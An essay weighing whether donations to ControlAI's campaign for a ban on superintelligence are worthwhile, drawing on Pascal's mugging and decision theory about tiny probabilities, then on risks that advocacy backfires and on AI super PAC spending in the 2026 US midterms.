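Even if ControlAI is right that $50 million would give a 10% chance of a ban, an individual donor is very unlikely to make the difference. A gift of $10,000 is one five-thousandth of that sum, so if every dollar contributes equally, the gift has about one chance in 50,000 of bringing about the ban. Some people see this as a reason not to give, and compare the case for giving to a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

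Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, invented the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if he names a large enough number, the expected harm from refusing exceeds the value of five dollars. In a later version, from *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), the mugger promises Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal believes that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, so however small a chance he gives the promise, the mugger can offer enough days to make handing over the money look like a good bet.

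Karnofsky thinks shrinkage solves the problem. In his example, the donor's prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, in ordinary units of value. A stranger claims that an action is worth X, with a typical error that is also X. The corrected value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so once the claim exceeds 1, promising more weakens the stranger's case.

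This correction works only because the error grows as fast as the claim and the prior has thin tails. If claims are instead measured in powers of ten with a fixed error, larger claims are still worth more after correction. A mugger's promise of 10 to the power of 100 would still be worth 10 to the power of 20. Ord also rejected Karnofsky's choice of prior for the mugger's case.

Whatever prior a donor uses, the campaign for a ban differs from the mugging. The mugger can choose the stakes after hearing the odds, and his word is the only evidence he offers. ControlAI's 10% depends on claims about lawmakers, advertising and treaties, which a donor can compare with past campaigns and outside forecasts. The one-in-50,000 chance is also small mainly because the gift is small. If 5,000 people each give $10,000, together they fund the whole 10% chance. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* makes a similar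 comparison with voting, which most people consider reasonable although one vote hardly ever decides an election.

Donors who backed many campaigns of this kind would also see results. If 50 unrelated campaigns each had a 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 99.5%. By contrast, if everyone alive accepted a mugger's offer that had a 1 in 10^20 chance of paying out, almost certainly nobody would collect.

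All of this assumes that the 10% is roughly right. Some donors would give even if it were wildly wrong, by reasoning closer to Pascal's. At $3,710 per life, $10,000 spent on bed nets saves about 2.7 children. If a single year's $50 million were enough to win a ban, and the ban cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, the same gift to the campaign would save more lives on average as long as the campaign had at least a one in 60,000 chance of success. That counts only the eight billion people alive today. If the donor also counts 10 to the power of 17 future people, the campaign needs only a one in 700 billion chance. No realistic evidence about ControlAI's performance could bring a donor's estimate that low.

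*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by Balfour, gives an extreme case of this reasoning. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint. He argues from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect it, so he doesn't need to claim magic powers. If Pascal should decide by expected value alone, this argument could persuade him, and one of the same form could persuade an AI-safety donor.

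### Should a tiny chance of something vast decide?

Philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake to follow expected value when it favors tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the person's chance of getting any more life is less than one in 10 to the power of 21.

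Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value risky options must accept one of three unpleasant results. Under a "reckless" theory, a person should give up any guaranteed benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Under a "timid" theory, a person may sometimes turn down an enormously better prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third result is that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

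Ignoring outcomes below some threshold of probability is a simple way to be timid, but it gives odd results for donations. Beckstead and Thomas use a threshold of one in 100,000 as an illustration. A $10,000 gift to ControlAI's campaign, with a one in 50,000 chance of securing a ban, would be above that threshold, and a $1,000 gift, with a one in 500,000 chance, would be below it. Ten people giving $1,000 each would all have to ignore the possibility of a ban, while one person giving $10,000 would have to count it, although the campaign receives the same money.

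A donor could instead hold that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point extra lives hardly matter. The importance of helping people today could then depend on how much good had already happened in distant galaxies. This view also leads to extreme caution. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss that gives either 10 billion years of happy life or an hour of misery. A person for whom value is nearly at its limit would refuse to swap that toss for one that gives either 10^80 years of happy life or an hour and one second of misery.

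Recklessness also has problems. It implies that even the smallest chance of an infinite benefit is better than the certainty of any finite one. Given some weak assumptions, it also allows a gamble to be better than each of its possible prizes, so someone who won any of them would want to trade it for another go.

Wilkinson thinks a willingness to take such long shots, which he calls fanaticism, is easier to accept than the alternatives. In his main example, a donor can either spend $2,000 on bed nets and save a life for certain, or fund speculative physics research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. He admits that choosing the research feels wrong, but argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a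 million. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, so they don't make enough decisions for long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and that some long shots will succeed if enough people take them. This reply is convincing for a gift with a one in 50,000 chance of success, since thousands of donors support the same cause. It is much less convincing for a chance of one in 10 to the power of 100, which Wilkinson would also accept, because Earth will never have nearly enough donors.

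In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the demand for a single rule and argues that people can set formal decision theory aside when it gives absurd answers about huge values, since they managed without it for most of history. A donor who agrees could calculate expected values for ordinary gifts and stop when the numbers become implausibly large, but would have to judge where that point is.

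Many donors can avoid the dispute by deciding, before they look at a group's estimate, the lowest chance of success they would accept. If a donor's minimum is 1%, evidence that the campaign's true chance is 0.1% will change their mind. If it is one in a billion, nothing the group reports about its meetings or budget is likely to matter, and the decision to give depends on whether Wilkinson is right.

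## Can advocacy make things worse?

Most calculations so far assume that a failed campaign does no harm. But a campaign could make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by convincing a government that it must build superintelligence before its rivals do. If a campaign has a 10% chance of success and a 3% chance of doing as much harm as success would do good, the possible harm reduces its expected value by 30%. If the chance of harm is 12%, the campaign does more harm than good on average. The table gives the expected value as a percentage of the value of success.

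| Chance of harm | Harm half as large as the benefit | Equally large | Twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3% | 8.5 | 7 | 4 |
| 6% | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| 12% | 4 | −2 | −14 |

Donors can tolerate big errors about the size of a benefit. On the assumptions used earlier, ControlAI's campaign would cost $150 million and save 80 million lives on average. If that estimate of lives saved is a hundred times too high, the campaign would still cost less than $200 per life saved, far less than bed nets. A much smaller error about the chance of harm can reverse the decision. If the campaign has an 8% chance of doing as much harm as its success would do good, it would save 16 million lives on average. If that chance is 12%, it would cause 16 million deaths on average.

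Counting future generations doesn't offset the risk of harm, because it multiplies the losses as well as the gains. Supporting many campaigns doesn't help either if they share a strategy that backfires. Donors also can't detect the risk by shrinking estimates on a scale of powers of ten, since every score on that scale stands for a positive amount of good.

A donor who doubts that a campaign will have much effect should usually lower their estimates of both its chance of success and its chance of doing harm, because a group that lawmakers ignore is unlikely to start an arms race. Whether the campaign's expected effect is good or bad depends on how the chance and size of harm compare with those of success.

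The harm a campaign can do also depends on how high the risk already is. If the risk of extinction is 90%, a campaign can raise it by at most ten percentage points but could lower it by up to 90. If the risk is 10%, those limits are reversed. One defender of ControlAI's plan thinks everyone will almost certainly die without a ban, and so sees little to lose. People who disagree about whether advocacy is too risky may be disagreeing about how high the risk of extinction already is. These limits apply only to extinction, and a campaign could also do other harm, such as delaying medical advances or encouraging governments to use AI against their own citizens.

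### Warnings that attract builders

Critics of ControlAI's plan point to the founding of OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote in early emails that he feared AI could cause human extinction, and he responded by helping to start a company that builds it. One critic expects politicians to behave the same way, because their job is to gain power and they will want AI if advocates convince them it could be a superweapon. The critic would rather build a mass movement strong enough to overrule people in power, so the objection is more to briefing politicians than to advocacy in general.

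A member of ControlAI's team replied that Sam Altman was already an entrepreneur and Dario Amodei already an AI researcher, so both carried on with their usual work. The team member added that government decisions involve many more people, which should favour caution, and that a superintelligence that escapes its owner's control gives the owner no power.

That last argument works only if politicians accept the whole warning. A minister who believes that superintelligence would be powerful, but not that it would be uncontrollable, has learned only a reason to want it. Doescher (2026) reaches the conclusion in her title, *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, after the same public warnings that led others to call for a slowdown.

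The founding of OpenAI shows that warnings about AI can backfire, but it doesn't show how often they do. Google had already bought the AI company DeepMind, so a race might have developed anyway. Another briefing also adds less to the risk of a race now than it would have in 2015, because the leading governments already treat AI as strategically important. A donor could ask ControlAI to check, some months after a briefing, whether lawmakers remember AI's dangers or mainly its power.

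### Weak laws that block stronger ones

Passing a weak law can do harm if legislators feel they have dealt with the problem. Suppose a strong law is worth 100 and a weak one 20, and the strong law has a 30% chance of passing later if the legislature does nothing now. Waiting is worth 30. Passing the weak law now is worth 20, plus 80 times the chance that legislators strengthen it later. If we ignore the harm from delay, passing the weak law is better than waiting only if that chance is above 12.5%.

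New York's RAISE Act shows why advocates worry that a weak law could end the debate over a stronger one. After the governor negotiated a weaker version, the industry-backed committee Leading the Future supported it, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). The industry may have supported it because it costs companies little, or because companies feared a stricter law. But New York legislators have already proposed a stronger version, so the first law hasn't ended the debate.

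A federal law could do more damage by overriding stricter state laws. Brad Carson, who heads the pro-safety group Public First Action, told CNBC that this would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress passed comprehensive rules. Whether it is worth giving up state laws for federal ones depends on how strong the federal rules are. Freitas-Groff found that policies often last for decades. This presumably applies to flawed laws too, so the harm from a bad trade could last just as long.

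A strong law could also go too far. One reader asked ControlAI what it would do if the coalition behind a ban included people who then wanted to ban other technologies. ControlAI said it would work on institutions that help people live safely alongside powerful AI, but such a small group might have little control over the movement once the ban had passed.

### Clumsy advocates

The commenter who called donations to PauseAI US "net-negative" on Dickens's 2024 post cited a protest the group organised in February 2024 against OpenAI for "working with the Pentagon". According to the commenter, OpenAI was only helping a Pentagon research agency with open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing ways to prevent suicide among veterans. Some protesters reportedly felt deceived when they learned this.

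The commenter expected cybersecurity experts to be put off by a claim on PauseAI's website that criminals or other bad actors would more likely than not use AI to shut down the internet and cause society to collapse. Donors can check specific complaints like this, but the commenter was also raising money for a rival, the AI Safety and Governance Fund.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, argued with the critic about the protest. Dickens read their exchange and decided the mistake mattered less than the critic thought. He considers PauseAI US less competent than an ideal protest group but better than most possible ones. The group tries to make moderate policies look more reasonable, and this can still work if people see the group as extreme. But a reputation for misleading people would hurt the group, and might hurt other groups too.

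A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund raised a similar objection to the critic's own fund, worrying that its work would overwhelm the effective altruism community, which supports much of AI safety, with newcomers who didn't share the community's background. Dickens agreed that popular movements can go in unwanted directions, but replied that lobbying behind closed doors had already done so.

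Speculative warnings can put off people who would support regulation for other reasons. In *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation*, published in the left-wing magazine *The American Prospect*, Cooper (2026) objects to "strange nerds distributing imaginary stories on the internet". His complaint is about the evidence, so a group could answer it by relying more on documented incidents.

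There is little sign that an ordinary briefing does much damage. In Camp and colleagues' experiment, the veterans' advocate had no clear effect on cosponsorship, though it's possible that he lowered it by about five percentage points. Funders set a high standard partly because they fear clumsy advocacy, but that fear justifies refusing a group only if the group seems unusually careless or dishonest.

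### Opposition with $100 million

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It wants light regulation and a single national standard. By April 2026 it and its affiliates said they had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

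Safety advocates may have provoked this opposition. The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) described the network as partly an attempt to "quash a philosophical debate" about AI overpowering humanity. The network's first target was Alex Bores, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

But the industry had other reasons to organise. The number of organisations lobbying Congress on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 462 in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. The AI industry also had the example of cryptocurrency companies, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily on elections in 2024. Congress later passed a major law those companies wanted.

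Some industry committee would therefore probably have appeared anyway, though safety bills may have brought it forward and made Bores a target. If the bills raised the chance of such a committee from 80% to 90%, they were responsible for a tenth of its spending on average. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts industry-side spending on candidates at $27.9 million. A tenth of that is $2.8 million, slightly more than Americans for Responsible Innovation spent in all of 2024. Any one group would be responsible for less.

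The attack also brought in money for groups that support regulation. Public First formed to oppose Leading the Future, and Anthropic said it gave $20 million to the group's non-profit arm because it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). Gage puts Anthropic's total at $40 million by November. Two newer committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. Together with Public First and its allies, they spent $44.4 million, about 60% more than the industry side.

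The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, but he lost (Sataua 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

Of the 26 candidates Leading the Future supported in primaries decided by the end of June, 25 won. That record looks impressive, but committees can raise their win rates by backing safe candidates. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that, in the 2026 elections, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

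The next table covers competitive races in the November 2026 midterms. The amounts come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Some include spending in primaries.

| Race | Industry side | Pro-regulation side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | None listed | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
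| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Also opposed Flint | Sam Forstag (Democrat) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (Democrat) |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz |
| Colorado, 8th District | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
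| Alabama, 2nd District | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts |

Leading the Future lost all three competitive races in which it backed a Republican. All ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together opposed also lost. But Democrats won six of the seven races in the table, and in the seventh, Nebraska, the Republican's main opponent was an independent. In Florida, a Democrat backed by the industry beat a Republican backed by the safety side. Party therefore predicts these results better than AI backing does. Gage also warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from a national swing in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

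Polls don't settle how much AI mattered, because AI can worry most voters without deciding many votes. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people cited issues such as corruption and the cost of living. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when a pre-election poll asked people to name their single most important issue, fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centres.

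The attack on Bores may have helped him. He wasn't close to being the frontrunner when it began (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Encode's Nathan Calvin credits the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios, 2026, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Calvin's group campaigned for the RAISE Act, so he has a reason to see it that way. But Altman also said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

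The opposition could still do harm that election results don't show. A legislator might decide not to introduce an AI bill because she fears an $8 million campaign against her, and that decision would leave no record. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028.

### When the issue belongs to one party

Members of Congress have already divided by party over data centres. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports *Newsweek* ratings of their positions on AI, from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a booster. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, although party differences on other AI issues were mixed.

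Voters may be less divided by party. Rouhandeh cites a September 2026 CNN poll in which more than 75% of respondents had fears and concerns about the growth of AI, which would be hard to reach without many Republicans. In November, voters in ten states voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But people can dislike a nearby data centre, or worry about AI in general, without supporting safety audits or a ban on superintelligence.

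Voters may start to adopt their party leaders' views on AI. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, called the alarm about AI a political ploy. Wilcox (2026) accuses Anthropic of spreading fear to rig regulation in its favour in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, a column in the conservative outlet Blaze Media. Advocacy groups that work with Anthropic-funded committees may find it harder to persuade readers who believe this.

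Some campaigners want the parties to divide over AI. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together hope to make Democrats the party that stands up to AI companies. By late October, AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Public First tried to support both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Advocates are only partly responsible for the division, since Trump had already made the AI industry central to his economic programme.

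A cause tied to one party can benefit when that party wins. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks the Democrats' victory has made strong AI legislation much more likely, and reported the day after the election that they might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. But a bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. With those totals, Democrats would need votes from four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and from eleven Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

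A campaign that wins more Democratic support but loses these Republicans could make a federal law less likely while Trump is president. Republican allies are therefore especially valuable, and some remain. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill, and he went on to win his June 2026 race for Utah's state Senate. Donors should ask an advocacy group which Republicans are still willing to talk to it.
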